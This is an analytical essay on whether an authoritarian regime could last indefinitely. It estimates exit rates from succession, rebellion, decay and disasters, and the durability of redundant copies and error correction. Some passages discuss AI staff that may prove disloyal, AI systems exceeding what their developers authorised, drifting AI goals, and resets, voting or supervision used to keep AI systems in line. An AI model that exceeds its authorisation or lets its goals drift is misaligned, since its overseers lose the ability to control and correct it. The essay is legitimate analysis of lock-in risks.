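Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Some rulers have tried to avoid it by extending their own lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in public money on life-extension research, whose main product was reportedly a yogurt drink, and Kim Il-sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

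If the research worked, it might help less than they hoped. Finnveden and his co-authors report an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer without ageing. Sandberg described the work to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He took political scientists' records of leaders, picked out the most authoritarian, and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for estimating how much a factor such as age multiplies an exit rate. He then used the model to simulate how long these leaders would stay in power if they didn't age. Their actual average was about 12 years, so four more years would be a gain of about a third.

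Sandberg says a dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, falls as he gets rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But relatively few dictators die of natural causes. Most fall to the powerful people around them, who get tired of waiting.

If we treat the rates as constant for simplicity, an average of 12 years in power means that dictators lose power at about 8.3% a year, and an average of 16 years without ageing means 6.3%. Ageing would then account for about a quarter of the rate at which they lose power. If each change of leader has a 10% chance of ending the regime, abolishing ageing would cut the exit rate from leadership changes only from 0.83% a year to 0.63%, because coups would continue and each successful one brings a new leader.

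Caplan has put the chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had worked at 80%, according to Wiblin and Harris. That implies an exit rate of about 0.34% a year between Stalin's death in 1953 and their interview in 2018. At the average rate for Sandberg's ageless dictators, the chance would be about 2%. That is surely too low for Stalin, who had ruled for nearly three decades and killed most of his serious rivals. But Caplan's figure would require Stalin's exit rate to be about one-eighteenth of the average for ageless dictators.

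The average may be the wrong number for someone worried about permanence. If one ageless dictator in a hundred ruled for a thousand years, that one would add ten years to the average, more than Sandberg's whole estimate of four years. The data come entirely from rulers who aged, so they can't rule out even a 1% chance of a thousand-year ruler, as the estimate would if taken literally. They can show how removing aging would change a reign of ordinary length, but not what a ruler might do in his second century in power.

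Medicine may already be keeping dictators in office longer. Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives and a lower chance of removal explain this rise better than taking power at an older age. Nyrup also finds that older dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Poverty and war can bring down a regime, so older rulers may lose some of the safety they gain from longer lives.

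Sandberg worries more about universities than about dictatorships. A professor who never aged could keep getting better at academic intrigue and keep his chair forever, which might slow progress if science advances mainly when older scientists die. Sandberg says the evidence for that theory is mixed, and suggests term limits, perhaps a century in any one job. MacAskill similarly worries that moral progress may depend on people who grow up without strong pressure to share their elders' views. A society that could design its descendants might remove that source of change, even without a dictator.

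### New technology and new values

Technology can change which values succeed and how ideas spread. Finnveden and his co-authors cite agriculture, which favoured hierarchy by bringing larger groups together, and the printing press, which helped to spread Protestantism. They propose that new inventions could no longer upset a regime after technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology.

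Unlike the other remedies, this one comes with a simple reason why the total hazard might be finite. Suppose there are only fifty disruptive inventions left to make and each has a 1% chance of bringing down the regime. The regime has a 61% chance of surviving all fifty, whether they take a century or a million years. This result depends on the assumption that inventions will run out after fairly few more. No civilisation has run out of them yet, and it is hard to see how a government could be sure that its own had.

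If a society reaches technological maturity, with nothing left to invent, progress can't resume and the exit rate from technological stagnation is zero by definition. But most people who fear stagnation are thinking of a society that stops while there is still a great deal to discover.

A regime could also stop research before maturity. This would prevent new technology from disrupting it, but would leave it with only the protection it already had. If the invented regime froze technology after dealing with coups, successions and invasion, it would still face a risk of 0.02% a year from "everything else", and would have given up the chance to develop a remedy. The freeze would also have to hold everywhere, because one secret laboratory might end it.

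Finnveden and his co-authors think that a dominant regime wouldn't need to wait for technological maturity. If one coalition already controls nearly all military and economic power, a new technology is unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow it. This is plausible, but it means that the regime's protection against new technology depends on its dominance over rivals, so losing that dominance would expose it to both dangers.

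### Rebellion

More than half of the post-war exits were revolts or coups, and the dictators Sandberg examined were mostly removed by their own associates, so the case for a very low exit rate depends heavily on whether the remedy for rebellion works.

Finnveden and his co-authors divide successful rebellions into those that the state's essential supporters launched or allowed, and those that succeeded despite these supporters' opposition. They argue that a regime could prevent the first kind by replacing the supporters with AI systems that share its goals, so that the ruler no longer depends on the loyalty of soldiers, police or tax collectors. It could prevent the second kind by combining overwhelming power with surveillance.

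They consider an extreme case in which an AI system as capable as a human watches every person all the time. Computer hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But they note that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year, which a world government could afford. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the regime could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

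The evidence that digital surveillance has already made autocracies last longer is thin, though people confidently predict that it will. 80,000 Hours says that surveillance may make it nearly impossible to build a resistance movement, but adds that new technology could also help resisters share information. Nyrup attributes part of the ageing of dictators to better strategies for staying in power. That fits the idea that surveillance helps, but the ageing trend covers the period since 1950, most of which came before digital surveillance, and it concerns leaders rather than regimes.

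A direct test would compare regimes of the same age and kind with and without such systems. Even that comparison could mislead, because rich regimes can afford more surveillance and frightened ones have more reason to buy it. The technology is also new. Suppose ten autocracies had used it for fifteen years each and none had fallen. By the rule of three, their exit rate could still be as high as 2% a year. That is below the post-war average of 3.8%, but such a record couldn't show whether surveillance could push the rate down to 0.02%.

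The argument depends even more on the assumption that AI staff would be loyal. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system the goals its developers choose. They expect the problem to be easier for a dominant regime, since human-level systems would be enough and the regime could use slow, expensive checks without losing ground to a competitor. Cases of AI systems exceeding what their developers authorised are evidence that loyalty doesn't come by default, but they don't show that a regime with decades to test its systems would fail to achieve it.

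Disloyal AI systems would add a new cause of exit to the sum. If they overthrew the dictator, his regime would end, but his subjects might be no better off. Finnveden and his co-authors think the likely alternative to loyal AI systems is a world ruled by disloyal ones, not a return to ordinary politics. An exit rate that counts any fall of the regime would then overstate the chance that his subjects' lives improve.

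MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He says such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and his co-authors warn that copies of a human mind could conflict with one another, because people want things for themselves. Stalin wanted to be in charge, and presumably each of his copies would too. They therefore expect newly designed AI systems to make better servants than copied people.

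MacAskill also thinks a future dictator might design citizens who sincerely support him. Surveillance would then be unnecessary, since nobody would want to rebel. This would remove rebellion as a cause of the regime's end, but only if the designers got the citizens' preferences right and no later experience changed them.

### Buying stability in stages

A regime wouldn't need all these remedies at the start. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a dominant government could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use those decades to make itself safe for a few centuries, and so on. This would let it spread out the cost, wait for better technology, and put off deciding exactly what to preserve.

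A regime's leaders might start lowering its exit rate for ordinary selfish reasons. If AGI greatly sped up technological change and war, rulers who only wanted to stay in power for their natural lives might have to build unusually stable institutions. Once they had built global enforcement and the means to check their AI systems, making the regime last many times longer might take little extra effort. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that each further gain could instead take more effort than the last.

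MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years, and in that time they make it very likely that they will last another twenty. During those twenty years they do the same for the next forty, and so on. He doesn't give a probability for "very likely", and how long the leaders last depends on how that probability changes from one stage to the next.

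The rule that yearly chances of exit must have a finite sum also applies to the chances of exit in each stage. If the stages last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, the regime passes its thousandth year within seven stages and its millionth within seventeen.

| Chance of failure in successive stages | Survives 7 stages (1,270 years) | Survives 17 stages (1.3 million years) | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
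| 10% every time | 48% | 17% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the stage number) | 77% | 70% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the top row, the yearly exit rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, the borderline case described earlier. The regime is certain to end eventually, but it has a one-in-six chance of lasting more than a million years. MacAskill's argument can therefore give serious reason to fear practical permanence even if it fails to establish strict permanence.

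Even in the top row, the rulers have to halve the average exit rate at each stage just to keep the chance of failure at 10%, because each stage is twice as long as the last. To halve the chance of failure from one stage to the next, they have to cut the rate to about a quarter. Any cause they overlook is more likely to end the regime in each successive stage. In the invented regime, "everything else", at 0.02% a year, has a 0.2% chance of ending the regime in the first stage (10 years), a 12% chance in the seventh (640 years) and a 64% chance in the tenth (5,120 years).

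So success in the early stages is weak evidence of escape velocity. A government could get through four or five stages by dealing with coups and successions, and its rulers might reasonably believe that the method was working. Rarer causes of exit would start to matter only much later, when the stages were long enough for them to occur.

MacAskill is more concerned with values than with particular regimes, and values may be easier to carry through the stages. He suggests that the American founders may have achieved something like escape velocity for their liberal ideas, which have lasted for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form and might one day shape AI-enforced institutions. Whether the ideas have lasted depends on how much change still counts as "recognisable". The founders' constitution permitted slavery, and someone who counts its abolition as a change of values would date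 an exit to 1865.

### The same argument in reverse

The constant-rate argument can also support the fear of permanence. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually end up in one. Karnofsky argues similarly that a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting new chances to change its mind, while even a few years under a government that favours lock-in could lock it in indefinitely.

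Entry into the stable state is certain on these assumptions, but the future is settled only if the exit rate is zero or adds up to a finite total over all time. Suppose instead that a free society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under an entrenched regime, and that such a regime has a 0.001% chance each year of giving way to a free society. Every regime and every free society would eventually end. Over a long enough future, people would spend about 99% of the time under entrenched regimes, because these would last on average a hundred times as long as the free periods between them.

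## Can copying and error correction bring the exit rate to zero?

Most remedies for a regime's weaknesses leave some risk, and nobody can say how fast that risk would shrink. Copying is an exception. If a regime keeps several copies of whatever it needs to survive and replaces each one it loses, a simple formula gives the risk of losing them all at once. Sandberg and Armstrong used this formula to calculate how many copies would give something a chance of lasting forever, and the number is surprisingly small.

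### How many copies are enough?

Suppose each copy has a chance m of being destroyed in any year, whatever happens to the others, and the survivors replace the missing copies at the end of the year. The chance that all N copies disappear in the same year is m^N. If m is 1% and there are five copies, that chance is 1 in 10 billion, so the average time to total loss is 10 billion years. Nearly all of the gain in survival time comes from replacing lost copies. Without replacement, the last of the five copies would disappear after about 230 years on average, compared with 100 years for a single copy.

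A fixed number of copies still gives a constant exit rate. To make the total hazard finite, the regime has to keep adding copies. Sandberg and Armstrong try a number that grows like a logarithm, N = log_a(t), where t is the age in years and a is the base. The yearly chance of total loss is then

m^(log_a t) = t^(log_a m) = t^(−ln(1/m)/ln a)

This is a power of t, so its sum is finite if the exponent is steeper than −1, which happens when a lies between 1 and 1/m. For m = 1%, the base has to be below 100. (Rounding to whole copies doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the yearly chance by a bounded factor.)

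| Age | Copies at the borderline (base 100) | One copy for each digit of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 3 | 7 |
| 1 billion years | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 trillion years | 6 | 13 |

The regime needs more copies than the middle column shows, because that number gives the borderline exit rate of 1/t. Adding one copy isn't enough, because dividing that rate by 100 still leaves the total hazard infinite. The number of extra copies has to keep growing, as it does with any logarithm base below 100.

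The last column does this comfortably. A regime that holds one copy in years 1 to 9, two in years 10 to 99, and so on has a total hazard of about 0.1 and a 90% chance of never losing its last copy. Nearly all the risk comes in the first nine years, when there is only one copy.

Lost copies also have to be replaced. Sandberg and Armstrong say that each copy must be recopied at a rate that approaches 1/m, or 100 for m = 1%. This looks like a mistake, because if 1% of the copies disappear each year, the survivors only have to multiply by 1/(1 − m), or about 1.01, to restore the original number.

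Eubanks has an example with much worse odds. Somebody stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds one drive a year, and rebuilds any that fail. The chance that the data survive forever is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289

Half of such collections disappear in the first year, but those that survive five years have a 97% chance of lasting forever. Starting with ten drives would raise the initial chance of lasting forever from 29% to 99.8%. Adding one drive a year is eventually far more than necessary. At a 50% loss rate, the borderline at a million years is about 20 drives, and Eubanks's collector would have a million.

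The same arithmetic helps a regime's opponents. Suppose a forbidden book starts with one hidden copy, and each year the secret police have a 50% chance of finding each copy. If the searches are independent, and readers replace the lost copies and add one more every year, the book has a 29% chance of surviving forever. To eliminate an idea, a regime therefore has to find every copy at about the same time, for instance by catching one reader who knows all the others.

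### If each copy becomes safer with time

Sandberg and Armstrong also let the risk to each copy fall with time as k·t^(−α), the case discussed earlier. A single copy can last forever if α is above 1. For α below 1, they say the number of copies still has to grow, in proportion to (1 − α)·log t.

A direct calculation gives a different answer if repairs happen once a year. The chance of losing all N copies in year t is

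(k·t^(−α))^N = k^N·t^(−αN)

This has a finite sum if αN is above 1, so a fixed number of copies is enough if it is greater than 1/α. For example, if each copy's risk starts at 1% a year and falls in proportion to one over the square root of time, α is 1/2 and three copies are enough.

| Copies | Chance of lasting 1,000,000 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a billion | 0 |
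| 2 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 99.9997% | 99.9997% |

The disagreement comes from the repair schedule. Sandberg and Armstrong measure time in units that get longer as the danger falls, so that each copy faces the same risk in every unit. They then apply their earlier result, which assumes one round of repairs per unit, so repairs become rarer as the danger falls. With α at 1/2, the gap between repairs grows in proportion to the square root of the regime's age. Because each copy is equally likely to disappear in every gap, a fixed number of copies has the same chance of total loss in every gap, so the number of copies has to grow after all. Their remark that one backup is enough when α equals 1 fits yearly repairs, but not this lengthening schedule.

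A regime could lose much of the benefit of safer copies by inspecting them less often. The schedule also matters when the risk of failure is constant. With five copies, halving the time between repairs cuts the exit rate to about a sixteenth, because after one copy fails, the other four must all fail before the next repair, and each is about half as likely to do so.

### Machines that correct their own errors

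Someone or something has to notice when a copy is lost and replace it correctly. If whatever does this is also unreliable, it isn't obvious that redundancy helps.

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied this problem for circuits in which every component sometimes gives the wrong output. His basic device is a "majority organ", which takes three inputs and outputs the answer that at least two of them give. If each input is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But if the majority organ also fails 1% of the time, its output is wrong about as often as the inputs were. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires throughout the circuit, and to use ranks of majority organs to repeatedly bring wires with the wrong value back into agreement with the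 rest. A few failures then don't change the bundle's message, and a thicker bundle makes it less likely that most of the wires are wrong.

Errors have to be corrected constantly and everywhere. Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, notes that running two computers side by side and comparing them occasionally doesn't help with a long computation, because both will probably have made errors between comparisons. He studies cellular automata, grids of simple cells that repeatedly update based on the values of their neighbours. In the best-known self-correcting example, Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. *Squeezing codes* (2025) describes it as the first known robust memory of this kind, and one of very few simple ones until recently.

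An infinite grid running Toom's rule can store a single bit forever if its cells fail rarely enough, but a finite grid can't. If each cell has at least a chance e of failing at each step, then n cells have at least a chance e^n of all failing at once, so the exit rate can't reach zero. It can be extremely low, however. *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata* (2023) explains that the protected lifetime grows exponentially with the memory's size, and *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit on the lifetime that is also exponential. With exponential growth, the required size increases only as the logarithm of the lifetime, as with Sandberg and Armstrong's copies.

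Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on error correction to keep a regime's values intact, and Finnveden has estimated what this would require over a billion years. He starts from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day, which gives a single bit a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. If the computer stores three copies of each bit and resets all three to the majority value once a day, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up a couple of million errors over that time. With five copies, there is about a 99.99% chance of no errors.

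That deals with stray bits but not with earthquakes, or with somebody deleting the file. For these, Finnveden imagines complete copies in different places, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day. This means that each site suffers a disaster about once every three years, which he considers pessimistic. He also assumes that the keepers notice each loss and replace the copy within a day. With five copies, the chance of losing them all on the same day is 0.001^5, or one in a million billion. A billion years contains about 365 billion days, so the chance of never losing all five is

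exp(−0.001^5 × 365,000,000,000) ≈ 99.96%

| Copies | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|
| 3 | less than 1 in 10^158 |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 99.96% |
| 6 | 99.99996% |

The full scheme keeps five copies of each bit at each of five sites, so it needs 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for everything a civilisation ever recorded, but a regime could reserve the scheme for a few crucial files. The five copies aren't permanent, because their number is fixed. They have a 69% chance of lasting a trillion years and a less than 3% chance of lasting ten trillion.

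### Copies that share a fate

All of these figures come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is correct only if the copies fail independently. Suppose Finnveden's five copies also face a common-mode risk, a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys every copy at once. Their chance of lasting a billion years then falls from 99.96% to less than 1 in 10^434. Adding more copies would not help, because the same event would destroy them too.

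Real storage systems quite often fail together. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2010) reviews evidence from large data centres and finds that disk failures are correlated, although the models behind manufacturers' claims usually treat them as independent. Every study of storage software he cites found bugs that could destroy data, and if all the copies run the same software, one bug can damage them all. At the San Diego Supercomputer Center, operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of the data losses over twenty years. Rosenthal concludes that the models give only a minimum rate of loss.

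No one could check the billion-year estimate by observation either. Rosenthal considers a much easier target, an even chance of keeping one petabyte undamaged for a century. To test it within a year, an experimenter might have to monitor a thousand petabyte systems. If they just met the standard, about five would be expected to show a single wrong bit. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that five copies disappear together less than once in a million billion days would take about eight trillion years of observation without a failure, so any confidence in that number has to come from the argument that the copies fail independently.

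Partial dependence between copies makes them less safe, but adding more copies can compensate. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fixed fraction of the copies always live or die together, while the rest are independent. If that fraction is half, eight copies are as safe as five independent ones. If it is nine-tenths, it takes forty copies to reach the same safety. The number of copies still has to grow only logarithmically with time, and even if correlation meant squaring that number, it would grow very slowly.

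They also apply their scheme to the repair system, which could miss a loss or make a bad replacement. A regime could keep several independent repair systems and add another layer to repair those, forming a slowly growing tree. But a design flaw in the tree could affect every branch, and they expect such shared risks to dominate once simultaneous accidents become very unlikely.

One way to reduce shared flaws is to vary the copies. Eubanks imagines an environment where acting is safe on every odd-numbered turn except turn 999, when it is deadly. Identical copies that have learned to act on odd turns all die together, but in a varied population some happen to skip that turn and survive. Variation is how life on Earth has lasted so long, but it suits a species better than a regime that wants to preserve one exact set of values, because varied copies would no longer preserve quite the same values.

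### Space, matter and repair time

A regime that wants a chance of lasting forever has to keep adding copies without end, unless it can keep making each copy safer. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the number of copies can't grow faster than the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light and each copy needs some matter. The regime needs only logarithmic growth, which is well within that limit. The expansion of the universe is a more serious limit, because it eventually puts all remaining matter out of reach. After that the number of copies stops growing, and the exit rate again has a floor above zero.

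The shortage of matter hardly limits permanence in practice. With a 1% yearly loss rate, the borderline number of copies is only 50 at an age of 10^100 years. Long before then, according to Sandberg and Armstrong, the universe might no longer contain stable matter to store anything in.

Moving copies farther apart makes their losses more independent but slows repair. Copies a thousand light-years apart are unlikely to suffer the same local disaster, but news of a loss takes at least a thousand years to arrive, and a replacement takes at least as long to come back. At a 1% annual risk of loss, a copy has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving the first thousand years, so all five would probably be gone before a replacement arrived. Distant copies would have to be much more durable, or each site would need local backups.

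Correcting an error gives off heat, and Gács observes that every cell in a three-dimensional block of self-correcting cells would need a separate route for its heat to escape. Such a block therefore can't be made arbitrarily large, although a flatter arrangement avoids the problem.

### A perfect record and a changed mind

Even a perfect copy of a regime's values might not keep the regime faithful to them. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, agrees with Finnveden and his co-authors about error correction and infers that a digital ruler could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". That doesn't follow from error correction alone, which only keeps a file the same. A regime survives through what its officials do, and they have to apply the file to situations its authors never imagined.

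Suppose the founder's teaching requires every citizen to swear loyalty at eighteen. A thousand years later, some inhabitants are computer programs that can be copied as adults. One official decides that a copy inherits the original's oath, and another decides that the copy has never sworn. Neither official has misread a word, and no error-correcting code would detect a fault in either. Enough decisions like this could make the regime unrecognisable even if its founding document were perfectly preserved.

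Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a regime could store minds instead of documents. It could preserve whole AI systems, or digital emulations of human brains, and ask them what the founders would have wanted. But a mind that governs has to learn, and learning may change what it wants. If an AI system's goals were stored separately from the rest of its thinking, protecting the file that held them would be enough to keep them fixed. In humans, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and his co-authors accept that new experiences might shift the values of similarly built AI systems. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI system's goals may be reinterpreted when it updates its own software or builds a successor.

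Eubanks gives a more abstract reason for doubt. Suppose a robot's first rule is never to destroy itself, but it can rewrite its own rules to cope with new dangers. To be sure of keeping the first rule, it would have to foresee every later change that each rewrite might lead to. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Eubanks applies this to whether a self-modifying system will ever drop its rule. Eubanks acknowledges that engineers might still be able to design a particular system whose behaviour they can verify. The argument therefore shows that the guarantee may be hard to get, but it doesn't show that drift is inevitable.

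Finnveden and his co-authors propose several safeguards against drift that treat a changed mind somewhat like a damaged copy. The regime could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier state, have many of them vote on important decisions, or have some supervise others.

Voting works well against independent lapses. If each of five systems has a 1% chance of drifting in a given year, the chance that at least three drift is about 1 in 100,000. But copies of the same system may all find the same argument persuasive, which brings the chance back to 1%. Supervision has a similar weakness, and the supervisor may drift too. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) considers making one AI system the guardian of another's goals and doubts that this would work for systems at or above the human level, though it presents this doubt as a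 strong feeling, not a proof.

Resetting is the most direct remedy, since a system that has just returned to its original state has had no time to drift. It has also forgotten whatever it had learned. The regime could hand it notes about new inventions and new enemies, but the notes might contain the same reasoning that changed its predecessor's mind. (Formation Research even lists restarts as a way to end a lock-in, because a ruler who has just restarted may no longer understand the world well enough to control it.)

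A made-up example shows how this can produce a floor on the exit rate. Suppose a regime resets its systems every T years. Drift adds 0.001% × T to the yearly rate, and being out of date adds 0.1%/T.

| Time between resets | Exit rate from drift | Exit rate from ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.101% |
| 10 years | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.101% |

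Ten years is the best choice, and the regime would then last 5,000 years on average. To make it last longer, the rulers would have to find a way for their systems to learn without drifting, or reduce how much the systems need to learn.

Finnveden and his co-authors think a sufficiently cautious regime could do the second. It could keep its AI systems to narrow tasks, avoid exposing them to questions that make them behave unpredictably, and in the extreme case stop all philosophical inquiry that might change anyone's values. Halting technological progress as well would leave even less to learn, which gives a regime that relies on resets a reason to prefer stagnation. But a disease, a change in the climate or a visitor from another star could still present its systems with a problem that none of their stored copies had faced.

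## What might keep the exit rate above zero?

A regime that stops learning to keep its values fixed may still face opponents who keep changing. An evolutionary psychologist raises this objection to permanence in the forum post *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* If it holds for every regime, the exit rate has a floor above zero and no regime can last forever. Other arguments for a floor are based on the decay of old institutions, disasters no government controls, and causes nobody has thought of yet.

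### Rulers who adapt and rulers who don't

The psychologist first argues that as long as a regime's subjects reproduce with some inherited variation, any trait that helps them evade the regime and raise more children will spread. The ruling family changes too, because children inherit a random half of each parent's genes and tend to fall back towards the average. The psychologist therefore asks how any global system of oppression could last more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years.

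The author thinks even an AI ruler with fixed goals would face a dilemma. If its values and priorities never change, it is "static and brittle", and its subjects will eventually stumble on tricks it can't counter, as gazelles would if cheetahs stopped evolving. If it adapts faster than its subjects, its goals will change too, and the original form of oppression won't be permanent.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that a ruler can't change its methods without changing its goals. But an immune system produces new antibodies throughout life and keeps protecting the same body. In the Forethought text on AGI and lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly expect that distant branches of one institution could develop different procedures while keeping the same goals, and could settle their differences by a method fixed in advance. Nobody knows whether AI systems can keep methods and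 goals this separate. If adapting always carries some minimum risk of changing the ruler's goals, the exit rate has a floor, but the post doesn't show that such a minimum exists.

The first half of the dilemma is stronger, but biological evolution is slow. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a trait that helps people evade the regime, and carriers have 1% more surviving children than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% each generation, so it takes about 690 generations, or 17,000 years, before half the population carries the trait. With a 10% advantage it takes about 1,800 years. Evolution is therefore a minor threat to a regime over Caplan's thousand years but a much bigger one over a million.

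One commenter on the post suggests that AI could develop too quickly for humans to evolve in response, just as other mammals aren't keeping up with us. That speed would help only a ruler that changes its methods.

Another commenter, Jackson, suggests that a regime could take control of reproduction. It might sterilise everybody and raise children in artificial wombs, or engineer people to be docile. Selection would then work in the regime's favour, because the trait would become rarer if its carriers had 1% fewer children than other people. But the regime would have to recognise the trait, and if it bred only from people who seemed obedient, it would also select people who were good at pretending.

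Jackson also points out that multicellular organisms have kept their own cells from rebelling, as cancer cells do, for several hundred million years, and that this doesn't seem to have become harder. The comparison is less reassuring for a single world government, which would have no others to replace it. Individual animals often die of cancer, but their species survives because other animals carry on.

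Complete stagnation would leave the ruler with little to learn, but the subjects would still evolve unless the regime controlled their reproduction or did without them. Finnveden and his co-authors note that a dominant institution with no need for humans could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, though they think stability requires far less. Such a population might hardly evolve, because natural selection needs variation, and error correction could make copying mistakes practically nonexistent. Copies with different experiences would still differ a little.

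The psychologist also doubts that an AI ruler would keep human subjects for long. If it wanted their labour, it could probably find a cheaper substitute, much as people may one day grow meat without raising animals. In that case, the psychologist says, the danger is extinction, not lasting totalitarianism. Extinction would end the oppression without anyone escaping it.

### Decay with age

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that a world government might decay from within, even without clever opponents. One of his main examples is software. Programmers alter a large system to add features or suit new hardware, and each hasty change ties together parts that used to be separate. The system becomes harder to change, and eventually its owners usually discard it and write a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems grow more tangled in much the same way. In *Rot*, an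 episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Agnes Callard adds that many systems improve before they decay, and Hanson agrees that this is very common.

If decay makes a regime's exit rate rise with age, its total hazard is infinite and it can't last forever. Decay can also greatly reduce the regime's chance of lasting even a few thousand years. Suppose the rate starts at 0.01% a year and doubles every 200 years. The regime then has a 41% chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 90% at a constant rate, and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting two thousand years, compared with 82%.

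Maintenance could prevent most of this. Programmers sometimes "refactor" a system, tidying its structure without replacing it, and Hanson compares this to Emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law. If the regime in the example could restore itself to its original condition every 200 years, its exit rate would average about 0.014% a year and it would last about 7,000 years on average. Its exit rate would still never fall below 0.01% unless each overhaul left the regime safer than the one before. An overhaul can also end a regime, as Gorbachev's attempt to restructure the Soviet system did.

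Hanson's evidence that old systems decay is better than his evidence that they end. He cites Daepp's study, which found that firms have a constant exit rate, and another showing that older firms grow more slowly. He later added Scheffer's study of pre-modern states, but it found that the risk of ending stops rising after two centuries. A sluggish firm can lose its customers to a competitor, and somebody can write a replacement for bad software. A world government would have no competitor, so it might last a long time in poor condition. Hanson also notes that industries dominated by a few firms innovate less, and that heavy regulation has held back nuclear power. Both facts suggest that a decaying world government would prolong a stagnation, though they give little indication of when the government would fall.

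Software decays largely because people keep changing it to suit a changing world. A regime that froze society would have fewer changes to make, and Hanson asks whether a very simple, modular system could avoid the problem. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, but that one run as a futarchy might. Under futarchy, which he proposed, voters choose a society's goals and betting markets determine the policies most likely to achieve them. He worries that a futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible, while keeping its residents content, might be good at preventing rivals from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. So even Hanson doesn't treat decay as guaranteeing a minimum exit rate for every possible world government.

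### Disasters, aliens and the end of usable resources

A natural disaster that a regime can't prevent, such as a volcanic eruption, could end it. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse with no recovery, or about one in a million a year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years, so a regime would have to be harder to destroy than humanity is to be likely to last that long.

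A regime run by AI systems could arguably survive natural disasters. Diseases don't infect computers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can do worldwide damage mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. A regime with nuclear power, or with several years of stored energy, could wait for the sky to clear. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit Earth in the last 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere.

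Suppose these precautions cut the annual risk to 1 in 100 million. The regime would then have a 99% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years, but only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them for a billion. The precautions also protect the regime better than they protect its subjects, because a pandemic or a few years of darkness might kill everyone it ruled but leave its computers running.

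To last billions of years, a regime would have to leave Earth. Scientists expect complex life here to die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and they expect the Sun to consume the planet in seven to eight billion. A regime that only wanted to survive could settle a few solar systems a few light-years apart, but it would need better technology than we have now. According to the Forethought text, a regime that halted progress too early might be unable to leave before the planet became uninhabitable.

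Finnveden and his co-authors think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise secure regime, because aliens could already be stronger than the regime when the two first meet. Nobody has the data to estimate a yearly rate for this. Aliens who conquered the regime would end its rule, but they might then rule its subjects themselves.

The second law of thermodynamics implies that a civilisation will eventually run out of usable energy, so on standard physics no regime can last forever, however low its exit rate. This sets a deadline but doesn't add to the chance of exit in any year before it. It also gives nobody a chance to escape, because everybody living under the regime would run out of energy at the same time.

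They state their confidence separately for different parts of the argument:

| Claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could preserve its values as information, and a dominant one could prevent disruption | "solid" |
| It could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting | somewhat less certain |
| A civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years | "especially confident" |
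| A society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside | more likely than not; at least 20% as a more cautious figure |

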